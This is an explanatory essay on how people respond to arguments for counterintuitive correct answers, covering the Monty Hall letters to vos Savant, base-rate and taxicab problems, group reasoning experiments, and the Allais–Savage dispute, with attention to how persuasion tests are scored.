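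### The letters to vos Savant

Vos Savant, whom the Guinness Book of World Records had listed for the highest IQ, answered the question in Parade magazine in September 1990. She wrote that the contestant should switch, gave the odds, and used the million doors to illustrate the answer. She estimated that she received 10,000 letters, most of them hostile. A Georgetown mathematician asked her, "How many irate mathematicians are needed to get you to change your mind?" Tierney reported that close to 1,000 of the letters were signed with PhDs.

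Later writers have misreported the figures for these letters. Weiner reproduces a follow-up column in which she wrote that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her answer, and that overall nine out of ten readers disagreed. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2017) who owns her columns also gives 65% as the share of university letters against her. But Williams (1991), in *Appendix D*, applies the 92% to all the writers, and Lee and Burns (2015), in *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer*, write that 65% of the 10,000 letters came from universities. That can't be right if her other figures are, because only about 74% of all the letters would then have been against her. For the total to be 90%, universities must have sent roughly 7% of the letters.

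The difference matters because the correct figures show that university writers disagreed less often than the public did. But neither percentage measures how many readers disagreed, because readers who agree with a columnist seldom write to say so.

The question, as printed, said that the host knew where the car was and opened a door with a goat, but not that he had to. This omission may excuse some of the critics, though hardly any of vos Savant's correspondents raised it. Mueser and Granberg examined more than 1,000 of the letters and found very few that fully recognised the role of the host's rule. Tierney played the game with Monty Hall at Hall's home, using cardboard doors. He won four cars in ten games when he stayed and eight in ten when he switched. Hall then reread the question, noticed the omission, and began offering a switch only when Tierney had already picked the car, and Tierney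 lost all of the next eight games.

Vos Savant defended her answer in three more columns and asked school classes to try the game with paper cups and pennies. Tierney wrote that more than 1,000 schools had tested it. According to Priceonomics, vos Savant reported that by the end of 1992 the share of readers who agreed with her had risen from 8% to 56%, and the share of academics from 35% to 71%. Sachs wrote to her again to admit his mistake.

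Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, was also slow to accept the answer. In *When 'Proof' Isn't Enough*, Kucharski describes how Andrew Vázsonyi told his friend Erdős about the problem in 1995. Erdős replied that switching should make no difference. He wanted a reason why it would, but Vázsonyi, who had worked through the possible cases, had no common-sense explanation. Pinker writes that only repeated simulations changed Erdős's mind. Mueser and Granberg write that even after watching a simulation, he still had trouble understanding why switching was better.

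### Demonstrations and simulations

Lee and Burns tested how much a better demonstration helps. They recruited psychology students, left out those who already knew the problem or answered it correctly, and divided the remaining 120 into three equal groups. One group read a two-sentence statement that switching wins two times in three. Another read the same statement with a diagram showing the three possible arrangements of the car and goats and what the host would do in each. The last group played 50 simulated games, saw how often they had won by staying and by switching, and then read the statement. Everyone rated how convinced they were that switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1 (completely unconvinced) to 5 (completely convinced).

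The average was 2.18 after the bare statement, 2.80 after the diagram and 3.33 after the simulation. Even the students who played 50 games in the simulation were on average only a little above the middle of the scale. The diagram and the simulation were each significantly more convincing than the bare statement, but the difference between the two was not quite statistically significant. The extra time that the diagram and simulation took doesn't seem to explain their advantage, because within each group the students who spent longer on the solution were not significantly more convinced.

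Students who were better with numbers were less convinced by the bare statement (r = −0.41), as were those who did better on a short test of trick questions like the one about the bat and ball (r = −0.44). With 40 students in this group, the true strength of either relationship is very uncertain. Among students who played the simulation, numeracy made no clear difference (r = 0.10). Lee and Burns suggest that people who are usually right about mathematics have more reason to trust their own wrong answer. The result seems to conflict with vos Savant's letters, in which the university writers were the less hostile group. But Lee and Burns studied only people who had begun with the wrong answer, and mathematical training could make people more likely to get the problem right while making those who get it wrong harder to persuade.

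Simulation has an advantage over most of the popular arguments because its result depends on the host's rule. If a programmer makes the host open doors at random, switching no longer helps. But 50 games are weaker evidence than they may seem. Each game shows whether switching would have won, even if the player stayed. If switching would have won 33 of the 50, a typical result, the games favour a 2/3 chance of winning by switching over a 1/2 chance by about 13 to 1. A student who had been 99% sure of 1/2, and who relied on the games alone, should still be about 88% sure of it. She would need about 80 games to reach 50-50.

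Playing the game repeatedly also makes people more likely to switch. Lee and Burns cite an experiment by Granberg and Brown (1995) in which the share of people switching rose from 12% to 55% over 50 games, though nearly half were still staying at the end. Petrusz and colleagues mention a study in which feedback improved people's play without improving their grasp of the problem. Taking the host's part may improve understanding more, since the host can see that he usually has no choice about which door to open. Scientific American describes a 2003 study in which people who had considered the game from the host's side were more likely to recommend switching.

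A simulation can't persuade someone who distrusts the program. Hayes published the results of his simulation, but several readers were not persuaded. One offered to write a program showing that the world is flat. Hayes said he could publish his code, but conceded that it might contain an error or that he might have rigged it.

None of these studies had equally able advocates argue for the two answers. Lee and Burns gave every student only the case for 2/3, so nobody knows how convincing an equally good demonstration of the wrong answer would have been. An opponent could produce one by simulating a host who opens doors at random, leaving out the games in which he reveals the car, and showing that staying and switching win equally often. The judge would then have two working simulations with different results. She could settle the matter by checking which host follows the rule in the question,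 but Mueser and Granberg's findings with students suggest that she may not think to check this unless the honest advocate points it out.

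## Base-rate problems

People get the Monty Hall problem wrong because they overlook a rule, whereas in base-rate problems they overlook a number. That number, the base rate, is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. Casscells and colleagues posed the best-known example to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive, and you know nothing about her symptoms, what is the chance that she has the disease?

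If the test never misses a case and the person was picked at random, the correct answer is about 2%, though 95% is tempting.

### The two arguments

Someone can argue for 95% in one sentence: "The test is wrong 5% of the time, so a positive result is right 95% of the time."

The case for 2% is longer. Imagine testing 1,000 people chosen at random. On average, one of them has the disease, and she tests positive. The other 999 are healthy, but 5% of them, or about 50, test positive too. That makes about 51 positive results, only one of which belongs to someone who is ill. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

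P(ill | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

To follow the first argument, the judge has to subtract 5 from 100. To follow the second, she has to imagine a crowd that the question doesn't mention and keep track of several numbers. She also has to distinguish the 5% of healthy people who test positive from the 98% of positive results that come from healthy people, though the two sound alike. Then she has to accept that a positive result from a test that sounds accurate is nearly always wrong. An advocate can make this easier to believe by pointing out that a positive result still raises the chance of illness about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%.

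The advocate for 2% does have one short rebuttal, which is that the argument for 95% leaves out how common the disease is and so gives the same answer for any disease. If the disease had died out, every positive result would be false, but the argument would still give 95%. The longer argument, for 2%, takes prevalence into account. If half of the 1,000 people were ill, there would be 500 true positives and 25 false ones, and 95% would be right.

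### What doctors and students answered

According to Cosmides and Tooby (1996), 18% of the Harvard group answered 2% and 45% answered 95%. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (2014) reported that Arjun Manrai and colleagues later repeated the study with the same wording. They questioned 61 people (doctors, other hospital staff and medical students), and 14 of them (23%) answered correctly. Two of the ten students got it right, as did six of the 25 attending physicians, the most senior group. The most common answer was again 95%. The samples are too small for the rise from 18% to 23% to show improvement.

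Cosmides and Tooby gave the question to 25 Stanford students, of whom 3 answered 2% and 14 answered 95%. They then tested two explanations for why so many students answered 95%.

One of these explanations makes the answer reasonable. Doctors usually test people who have symptoms, and these people are much more likely to be ill than someone picked at random. A doctor who had no idea how likely the disease was might start from 50%, and a positive result should then raise her estimate to 95.2%. The other explanation is that people misread "false-positive rate" as the share of positive results that are false. If 5% of positive results were false, 95% would be correct.

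The two explanations predict almost the same answer when the false-positive rate is 5%, so Cosmides and Tooby raised it to 40% for another 25 students. At that rate, students who start from 50% should answer 71%, while those who misread "false-positive rate" should answer 60%. Fifteen students answered 60%, and one answered 71%.

Most of these students had therefore probably misread the question. When Cosmides and Tooby explained what the 5% meant, the share answering 95% fell to 32%, and the share answering 2% rose to 36%. Adding that a lottery had chosen the people tested didn't clearly change the results. The Harvard doctors may have had better reasons, because they knew from experience who gets tested, but Cosmides and Tooby couldn't find out what they were thinking.

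### Natural frequencies

The longer argument is easier to follow when the question itself gives counts of people. Natural frequencies are counts that keep cases in the proportions in which someone would come across them in life. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) illustrates the idea with an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, ten of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those ten had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 without the disease. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out that his chance of having the disease is 8/(8 + 95), or about 7.8%.

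A medical student who learns the same facts as probabilities has to combine a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The student can easily leave out the base rate because it is a separate number, but the physician's counts already reflect it, so she can't ignore it. She saw only eight ill people with the symptom because so few people were ill.

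Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. When the problems gave two numbers instead of three, the figures were 28% and 50%. An answer counted as correct only if the student gave the right number and written working that showed a valid method. A second study found that percentages of people ("1% of women have breast cancer") were no easier than chances for a single person. Percentages describe groups too, but they leave out how large each group is.

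Doctors also do better with natural frequencies. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, citing earlier work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, reports that clinicians given probabilities get such questions right only about 10% of the time. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians given frequencies answered correctly 46% of the time.

The average benefit across all studies is smaller. *On the Significance of Information* (Jacobs, 2021) summarises a meta-analysis in which McDowell and Jacobs combined 226 estimates. In the simplest kind of study, they would expect 4% of people to answer correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The odds of a correct answer are about seven times higher with natural frequencies, but three-quarters of people still get it wrong. A visual aid adds 22 or 23 percentage points with either wording.

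The Stanford students did much better than this. When Cosmides and Tooby gave them the disease question purely in counts, 72% of one group and 80% of another answered correctly. A third group had to mark the ill people and the positive results on a grid of 100 squares, using a prevalence of 1 in 100, and 92% got it right. Each group had only 25 students, all from a highly selective university, so the meta-analysis is a better guide to what an ordinary judge would do.

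### How wording can change the winner

Nobody in these experiments argued for 95%, so the results show where judges would start, not where they would end up after hearing both sides. But the starting point can decide the outcome. With the original wording, 56% of the Stanford students answered 95% and 12% answered 2%. When Cosmides and Tooby added counts to the percentages and spelled out the assumptions, 4% answered 95% and 56% answered 2%. The correct answer was the same both times. If the advocates then changed few minds, a both-sides persuasion test scored by the final share of judges on each side would support 95% with the original wording and 2% with the revised wording.

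A tester could run the test with both wordings and give no verdict if the winner changed, much as Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. This would stop the test from accepting 95%, but also from accepting 2%.

Letting the advocates restate the question seems better, because the honest one can then use counts whatever wording the tester chose. But the opponent can use counts too: "Take 100 people who test positive. The test is wrong about five of them, so 95 are ill." This sounds as concrete as the honest count, and it is the same misreading that Cosmides and Tooby found in their students. To reject it, the judge has to notice that the 5% in the question applies to healthy people, not to people who test positive. The honest advocate can point this out in a sentence, so the judge is more likely to reach the right answer than one who reads the question alone.

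### The taxicab problem

The 2% answer follows by arithmetic once a judge accepts that the person tested was picked at random and that the test misses nobody. The assumptions behind the standard answer to the taxicab problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, are more controversial. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In that city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests him under the conditions of that night and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Blue?

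The textbook answer is about 41%, although 80% is tempting. If the witness looked at 100 of the city's cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, but he would also call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs he called Blue would be Blue, so the cab was more likely to be Green even though he said it was Blue.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to the way this calculation uses the 15%. Blue cabs make up 15% of the cabs in the city, but the calculation needs their share of the cabs that have accidents like this one. The two shares are equal only if a Blue cab is as likely as a Green one to have such an accident, and the question doesn't say so. Blue cabs might do most of the night work, or their drivers might be more reckless. Suppose that a Blue cab is r times as likely as a Green cab to have an accident of this kind. The odds that the cab was Blue are then

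r × (15/85) × (80/20) ≈ 0.71 × r

The chance that the cab was Blue is 26% if r is 0.5, 41% if r is 1, and 51% if r is 1.5. In the last case, the cab was more likely to be Blue than Green. On Levi's view, someone who doesn't know how the companies' accident rates compare commits no fallacy by setting the 15% aside.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to the way the calculation uses the 80%. A witness who glimpses a cab in the dark has to decide how blue it must look before he will call it Blue. If he knows that most cabs in the city are Green, he should be more reluctant to say "Blue" than if the colours were equally common. A witness who called every cab Green would be right 85% of the time, more often than one who identified 80% of each colour correctly.

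The size of this effect depends on the witness. Suppose his impressions of Blue and Green cabs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that he scored 80% on each colour when the court showed him equal numbers of both. Suppose also that on the street he sets his standard for saying "Blue" to make as few mistakes as possible. Out of 1,000 cabs in the city, he would then call about 64 of the 150 Blue ones and about 26 of the 850 Green ones "Blue", so he would be right about 71% of the times he said "Blue".

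A defender of 41% can reply that the court tested the witness under the same conditions, so his error rates should be the same, and that without any information about accidents it is natural to treat all cabs alike. These assumptions are reasonable, but the judge has to supply them herself. The objections also don't show that 80% is correct. That answer follows if the two colours were equally likely before the witness spoke and his error rates stayed fixed, but those assumptions aren't in the question either.

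Natural frequencies can't settle this disagreement. The taxicab problem was one of the 15 that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used, and their students reached the answer of 41% more often with frequencies than with the usual probabilities. But the frequency version assumes that the witness would say "Blue" for 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and 17 of the 85 Green cabs, and that those 100 cabs are the right group to count. A judge who comes to accept 41% after reading it has checked the arithmetic but may never have considered whether the model fits the accident.

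A judge who hears a good argument for 41% and still rejects it may be ignoring the base rate. Or she may doubt that she can infer much about one crash from the number of cabs each company owns, and so have noticed something the advocate left out. A test that records only her final answer would not distinguish between these two reasons.

The tester could distinguish a judge who has made a mistake from one who disputes the model by asking a second question. In this version, a lottery picks one cab from all those in the city, and the court measured the witness's 80% accuracy on cabs picked by the same lottery. Neither objection applies here, so a judge who still answers 80% has made a mistake. If she accepts 41% for the lottery but not for the accident, she disputes the model, and the advocate has yet to answer her objection.

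The tester would have to make the lottery convincing. Cosmides and Tooby describe experiments in which Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank found that people used base rates only when they believed the sample was random. When the story made random sampling implausible, adding the word "random" didn't persuade them, but letting them draw the sample from an urn themselves did.

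## What happens when people hear arguments for both answers

The base-rate experiments recorded people's initial answers. Psychologists have also measured what people answer after someone argues with them, mostly using logic and arithmetic puzzles whose solutions nobody disputes. The correct answer often gains a lot of support, even when hardly anyone chooses it at first. Whether it would win a both-sides persuasion test depends partly on the scoring method.

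### Truth wins

In a puzzle called the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. About half of people choose the A and the 3. The right choice is the A and the 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 can break the rule, so the letter on the back of the 3 doesn't matter.

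People working alone solve this puzzle 10% to 20% of the time. When Moshman and Geil let people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it, according to a review of such experiments by Trouche and colleagues. If each of five members has a 20% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a majority will have the right answer in only about 6% of groups, so voting can't explain the improvement. But at least one member will have it in 67% of groups, close to the success rate that Moshman and Geil found. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", meaning that one member who understands the problem is enough to convince the others.

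Truth wins only when the answer is demonstrable. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for this:

1. The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The problem gives enough information to reach an answer within that system.
3. The members who can't solve the problem know enough about the system to recognise a correct solution when they hear one.
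4. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

The taxicab problem arguably doesn't give enough information, because it leaves out how often each company's cabs have accidents. The disease question gives enough information once the tester says that a lottery picked the patient, but many judges may not know enough about probability to recognise the correct solution.

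### Changing minds with a printed argument

A group may follow its most confident member instead of the best argument. To separate the two influences, Trouche and colleagues gave people written arguments, so no speaker's confidence could sway them. In their first experiment, which used the bat-and-ball problem, students who read an opposing argument corrected 18 of 40 wrong answers and abandoned none of 35 right ones.

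Earlier participants had supplied these arguments, and the researchers matched the two sides for length and number of clauses. Previous experimenters had usually written both arguments themselves, and they might have argued better for the answer they knew to be correct.

The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

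Trouche and colleagues recruited 215 people online and excluded 30 whose answers or reasons fitted neither of these two lines of thought. Of the remaining 185, only 19 had the right answer and could justify it. Everyone then read an argument against their own answer. All 19 kept the right answer, while 65 of the other 166 switched to it, and 62 of those 65 could explain why it was right.

Confidence did little to stop people from switching away from the wrong answer. More than a third of those who gave it chose the top of the scale, which meant they were as sure of it as of anything they believed. Of the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference well within chance. In the debate study mentioned earlier, by contrast, less confident judges benefited more, so confidence may matter less when an argument is short enough to grasp all at once.

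### The two scores on real data

In this experiment, 39% of the people who started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one, and no one switched the other way. Support for the correct answer rose from 19 people to 84, but 101 still held the wrong one. A both-sides persuasion test decided by final share rather than conversion rate would therefore have favored the wrong answer, even though the correct one can be proved in two sentences.

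Trouche and colleagues ran two variations that allow the same calculation. In one, everyone read both arguments, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a both-sides persuasion test. In the other, each person read an opposing argument drawn from a set of ten, five for each answer. The researchers had picked the ten arguments at random to make sure the original argument for the correct answer wasn't unusually good.

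| What each person read | Right and wrong at the start | Moved to the right answer | Left the right answer | Right and wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opposing argument | 19 and 166 | 65 (39%) | 0 | 84 and 101 |
| Both arguments | 5 and 50 | 21 (42%) | 0 | 26 and 29 |
| One opposing argument picked at random | 20 and 83 | 41 (49%) | 0 | 61 and 42 |

The puzzle was the same in every version of the test, and each time the correct answer had the higher conversion rate, meaning it won over a larger share of the people who started on the other side. But it ended with the larger share of people only when the arguments were picked randomly. In that version, 49% of the people who started with the wrong answer switched, compared with about 40% in the others, and 19% of people started with the correct answer, compared with about 10%. Either difference alone would have been enough to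 change which answer ended with more people.

To see how many people an unpopular truth has to convert, let p be the share of judges who start with the right answer, and suppose that none of them leave it. The right answer ends with a majority if the share of the others it converts, c, satisfies

c > (1/2 − p) / (1 − p)

If 10% of judges start with the right answer, the argument for it has to convert more than 44% of the rest to win a majority. If 30% do, it has to convert about 29% of the rest. If none do, it has to convert more than half of all the judges, which is hard for one short argument to do.

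The conversion rate avoids this handicap but is based on very few people. When 19 people hear a case for the wrong answer and none accept it, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. Even at 15%, the case for the right answer would have the higher conversion rate here. But on a question where that case converted only a tenth of the people who heard it, 19 people would be far too few to show which side had argued better. Fewer judges start with the right answer when it is more counterintuitive, which makes it harder to measure how well the opposing case works.

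### The same argument on a different puzzle

Trouche and colleagues tested whether people had switched because the argument for "yes" sounded clever, and would have accepted it even if it were wrong. They ran a changed-facts control, which reused the argument on a puzzle it didn't fit. The new question was whether a married person was looking at another married person. This is impossible to tell, because Paul is looking at Linda, who may or may not be married. Of the 26 people who correctly gave that answer, only one changed her mind after reading the same two arguments as before.

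The argument for "yes" therefore persuaded 42% of its opponents when its conclusion was true and about 4% when it was false. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 11, much higher than the ratios close to 1 that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 produced in conversation. The estimate is rough because, with only 26 people, the true rate for the false conclusion could be as high as 20%, which would lower the ratio to about 2.

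The control was also fairly easy to pass. The argument described a married person looking at an unmarried one, and the new question asked about two married people, so an attentive reader could spot the mismatch without working through the logic. The first answer that comes to mind was correct, so the argument had to overcome a correct intuition. A harder control would keep the question and the intuition the same and change a fact that readers tend to overlook, such as whether Monty Hall knows where the car is.

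### How far a good argument spreads

Small groups reach the truth partly because everyone can hear the person who knows it. In a larger group, the people who are convinced by that person have to convince others. Claidière and colleagues tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students worked on the bat-and-ball problem and the puzzle about Linda, first alone and then with their neighbours. Six groups could discuss the puzzles. In the other six, students could look at their neighbours' answers but had to stay silent.

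In the groups that talked, right answers spread from neighbour to neighbour, even in two groups where only 2 of 14 and 3 of 24 students had started with the right answer. In the silent groups, students could see that a neighbour disagreed but had no reason to think the neighbour was right, and right answers increased no faster than when students worked alone.

One of the groups that talked had no member with the right answer at the start, and still had none at the end. Small groups sometimes do find an answer that no member started with. Trouche and colleagues had students in Neuchâtel discuss the puzzle about Linda in groups of three to five, and three of the 11 groups that began without the right answer found it. A both-sides persuasion test avoids the problem by assigning someone to argue for each answer, so someone argues for the right answer even if nobody believes it, as long as it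 is one of the two answers the tester chose.

Arguments might also become less persuasive as people pass them on. To test this, Claidière and colleagues built online chains of eight generations. People in the first generation wrote arguments about the puzzle, and the researchers gave the second generation four complete arguments for the right answer. The third generation received new arguments written by people whom those four had persuaded, and so on. The arguments persuaded people about as often at the end of the chains as at the beginning.

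In another experiment, some people read only a fragment of an argument, such as the remark that the answer would be the same whatever Linda's marital status. Of those who had started with the wrong answer, 22% switched to the right one after reading a fragment, compared with 50% after reading a complete argument. But 69% of the people who switched after reading a fragment then wrote out a complete argument of their own, so they must have worked out the missing steps rather than simply repeating what they had read.

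These chains had help from the researchers, who passed on only complete, correct arguments. In Claidière and colleagues' own model of a population without such help, a tenth of each generation finds the answer alone, and everyone else hears an argument from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. If a share t of those who hear a correct argument accept it and can repeat it, the share x who know the truth settles where

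x = 0.1 + 0.9 × t × x

In the experiment with fragments, about a third of the people who read a complete argument accepted it and could give a complete one themselves. With t at 1/3, x is about 14%, barely more than the 10% who would have found the answer anyway. With t at 1/2, the truth reaches 18% of people if everyone hears one argument, but about half if everyone hears three. The students in Lyon could hear from up to eight neighbours and ask them questions, which may be why the truth spread so well there.

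Claidière and colleagues also tested whether popularity or authority could persuade people without an argument. They told some participants that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer, and told others that 45 of 50 had chosen the wrong one. Nobody in either group changed their mind. Two further groups received the same figures and also read an argument for each answer. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 62% switched to the right one when told it was the majority view, and 47% switched when told it was the minority view. That difference could be due to chance.

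Having the experimenters announce the correct answer was more effective. Of the people who had it wrong, 39% accepted the answer when it was announced without an argument, and 78% did when it came with one. But only 7 of the 22 who had accepted the announcement alone could give a sound argument for the answer, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read one. The experimenters never announced a false answer, though that might have persuaded people just as well. A tester should therefore give both advocates the same apparent authority, or none.

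### When confidence wins

Other experiments have found that confident people often prevail when they are wrong. In one by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, reported by Trouche and colleagues, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted the correct answer, but seven of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong one. With only 12 such pairs, the true rate of adopting the wrong answer could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%, but it is clearly far higher than the success rate of the printed arguments for wrong answers.

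Face-to-face discussion doesn't explain the difference. In 11 of the Neuchâtel groups, at least one student began with the right answer. The most confident student was wrong in four of these groups, yet all 11 settled on the right answer.

Luck may explain part of it, because when a problem offers a list of answers, some people guess the right one and can't defend it. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the person could also justify it, so everyone who supported the truth at the start had an argument for it. Silence may matter too. Aramovich and Larson, who also found that confidence had a large influence, noticed that people who alone had the right answer often kept quiet if they weren't sure of it. An advocate told to argue for the truth can't keep quiet, but may still be unable to explain it.

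A problem about a stamp collector shows how someone can know the right answer and still lose a debate. The collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He spent €140 and received €160, so he made €20. Many people say he made €10, because they reason that he gained €10 on the first sale, lost it by paying €80 for a stamp he had sold for €70, and gained €10 on the second sale.

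Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds this problem and two others that also have tempting wrong answers. When at least one child in a group had solved the problem, the group adopted the right answer in 14 of 15 cases on the other two problems, but in only 8 of 13 on the stamp problem. The children who said €20 had added up the payments correctly and could explain how. Trouche and colleagues suspect that these children couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument for €10, so the other children saw two calculations that both seemed sound. Johnson and Torcivia found something similar in 1967 with pairs of adults, using a problem about a horse instead of a stamp.

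The mistake is counting the €80 payment as a loss, even though the collector got a stamp for it. A better advocate could make this obvious by changing the story so that the collector buys and sells two different stamps. When Sander and Mathieu did this with undergraduates, the share making the mistake fell from 46% to 12%. To persuade people, an advocate for the correct answer may therefore also need to understand the mistake.

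Discussion can make people worse at a problem when they lack the concepts to follow the right answer. Levin and Druyan gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, the rate at which something turns. Children with wrong answers convinced children with right ones, and the groups did worse than individuals had. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children may have had better reasons for the wrong answer, given what they knew.

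### Informed change as evidence

All these experiments used problems with known answers. Decision theorists have tried to use the same kind of evidence when the right answer is in dispute, as with the sure-thing principle. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule for rational choice, under which people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whatever they choose.

Suppose you draw one of 100 numbered tickets and have to make two separate choices, each between a safe lottery and a risky one.

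| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| First choice, risky | $30 | $0 | $20 |
| Second choice, safe | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $30 | $0 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you take. Without them the two choices are identical, so Savage's principle requires you to play safe both times or take the risk both times. Many people play safe first and then take the risk. The economist Maurice Allais thought this reasonable. In the first choice the safe lottery makes $20 certain, and that certainty is worth something in itself. In the second you will probably win nothing anyway, so you may as well try for the larger prize. When Allais put choices like these to Savage in 1952, Savage's answers broke his own principle. Savage later decided they were a mistake and changed them.

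In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed them an argument for the position they hadn't taken, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. The experiment relied on what is now called the understanding/acceptance principle, which holds that if a rule is right, people should become more willing to accept it as they understand it better. The direction in which informed people change their choices is then evidence about which rule is right. A tester who picks the side that persuades better reasons in much the same way.

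Keith Stanovich and Richard West applied the idea to a series of problems in 1999. After people had answered, they read one argument for the textbook answer and one against it, and could then change their minds. The results varied with the problem:

- On most of them, more people moved to the textbook answer than away from it. The series included the sunk-cost problem, about whether money already spent is a reason to carry on, and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor that philosophers still argue over.
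- On the taxicab problem, people showed no strong tendency to move towards 41%.
- On a version of the disease question about a test for AIDS, they showed no strong tendency to move towards 2%.

Trouche and colleagues think the base-rate results are unsurprising, because experts have also had trouble agreeing on such problems. That is a fair defence of the people who rejected 41% for the taxicab problem, but it works less well for the AIDS question. That question stated that the patient was picked at random and that the 5% applied to people without AIDS, which rules out the two most natural excuses for answering 95%. The answer of 2% then follows by arithmetic. If a both-sides persuasion test had rejected 2% because people didn't move towards it, the test would have rejected the correct answer.

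Stanovich and West also tested a version of the principle that doesn't require showing people arguments. If people who reason better understand a problem better, their answers should be closer to the right one. On many problems, including the four-card selection task, people with higher scores on academic aptitude tests were more likely to give the textbook answer. But on the taxicab and AIDS problems, the people who ignored the base rate had higher scores. This may mean that the textbook answer to the taxicab problem is questionable, but for the AIDS problem it more likely means that able people can make the same mistake.

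Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, replied to a later article in which Stanovich and West defended the principle. He saw little evidence that anyone could successfully use it to choose between competing rules. His subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it", describes a person the principle doesn't account for. Such a person is a problem for the principle only if the rule is correct, but the principle was supposed to settle whether it is. Unlike a puzzle with a proof, the dispute between Savage and Allais has no independent check on the answer.

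### Rates and counts in the Allais choices

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 people and real money. Before reading any argument, 87 people followed Savage's principle and 60 broke it. Those who had followed it read Allais's argument, and those who had broken it read Savage's. Both groups then chose again.

Savage's argument brought 32 of the 60 (53%) into line with his principle. Allais's argument moved 31 of the 87 (36%) to his pattern, and two more of the 87 broke the principle in the opposite way, choosing the risky option first and the safe one second. Savage's argument had the higher conversion rate, by more than chance would usually produce. But his principle gained 32 followers and lost 33, so the number following it went from 87 to 86.

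The rate and the count disagree because one argument had more people to convert than the other. An answer with few supporters has many opponents, so even a weak argument for it can convert many people. Suppose 80 of 100 judges start with one answer and 20 with the other, and each argument converts a quarter of the judges who started with the other answer. The less popular answer gains 20 judges and loses 5, although the two arguments are equally persuasive. Stanovich and West's comparison of how many people moved each way therefore favoured whichever answer had fewer supporters at the start. The final share usually favours the answer that began ahead.

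| Score | Savage's principle | Allais's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate among those who read the argument | 53% | 36% |
| Number converted | 32 | 31 |
| Final number of people | 86 | 50 |

Even the conversion rates aren't directly comparable. Savage's argument converted 32 of the 60 people who had broken his principle, but 16 of those converts had taken the risk first and then played safe, a pattern that neither Savage nor Allais defended. Much of Savage's lead came from this group. The other 16 converts had begun with Allais's pattern, and the published figures imply that between 33 and 42 people had done so. Savage's argument therefore converted between 38% and 48% of the people who held the rival position, not much higher than the 36% for Allais's argument.

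The researchers concluded that Allais was right and that breaking the principle can be reasonable. Their strongest evidence is that the people who broke it were about evenly divided between the two patterns at first, but by the end 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the other. That suggests people were responding to reasons, since the pattern nobody argued for became much less common, but it doesn't show that Allais's reasons were better than Savage's.

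A different method has given results more favourable to Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule, while the rest left the conflict unresolved or dealt with it another way. People may accept a rule more readily when they read it in general terms than when they see what they would give up by following it in a particular case, so here too the tester's choice of presentation could determine which answer people favour.

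### Short puzzles and lay advocates

The puzzles on which the correct answer won most often are unusually favorable to it. The proof about Linda takes two sentences, and the judge can check every step using what they already know. The only obstacle is a wrong intuition. Correct arguments that have hundreds of steps or depend on unfamiliar concepts might be much less persuasive. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not be counterintuitive in the same way as non-Euclidean geometry. They point out that mathematicians quickly accepted Gödel's incompleteness theorem even though it upset the life's work of some of them, but those mathematicians were experts judging a proof in their own field.

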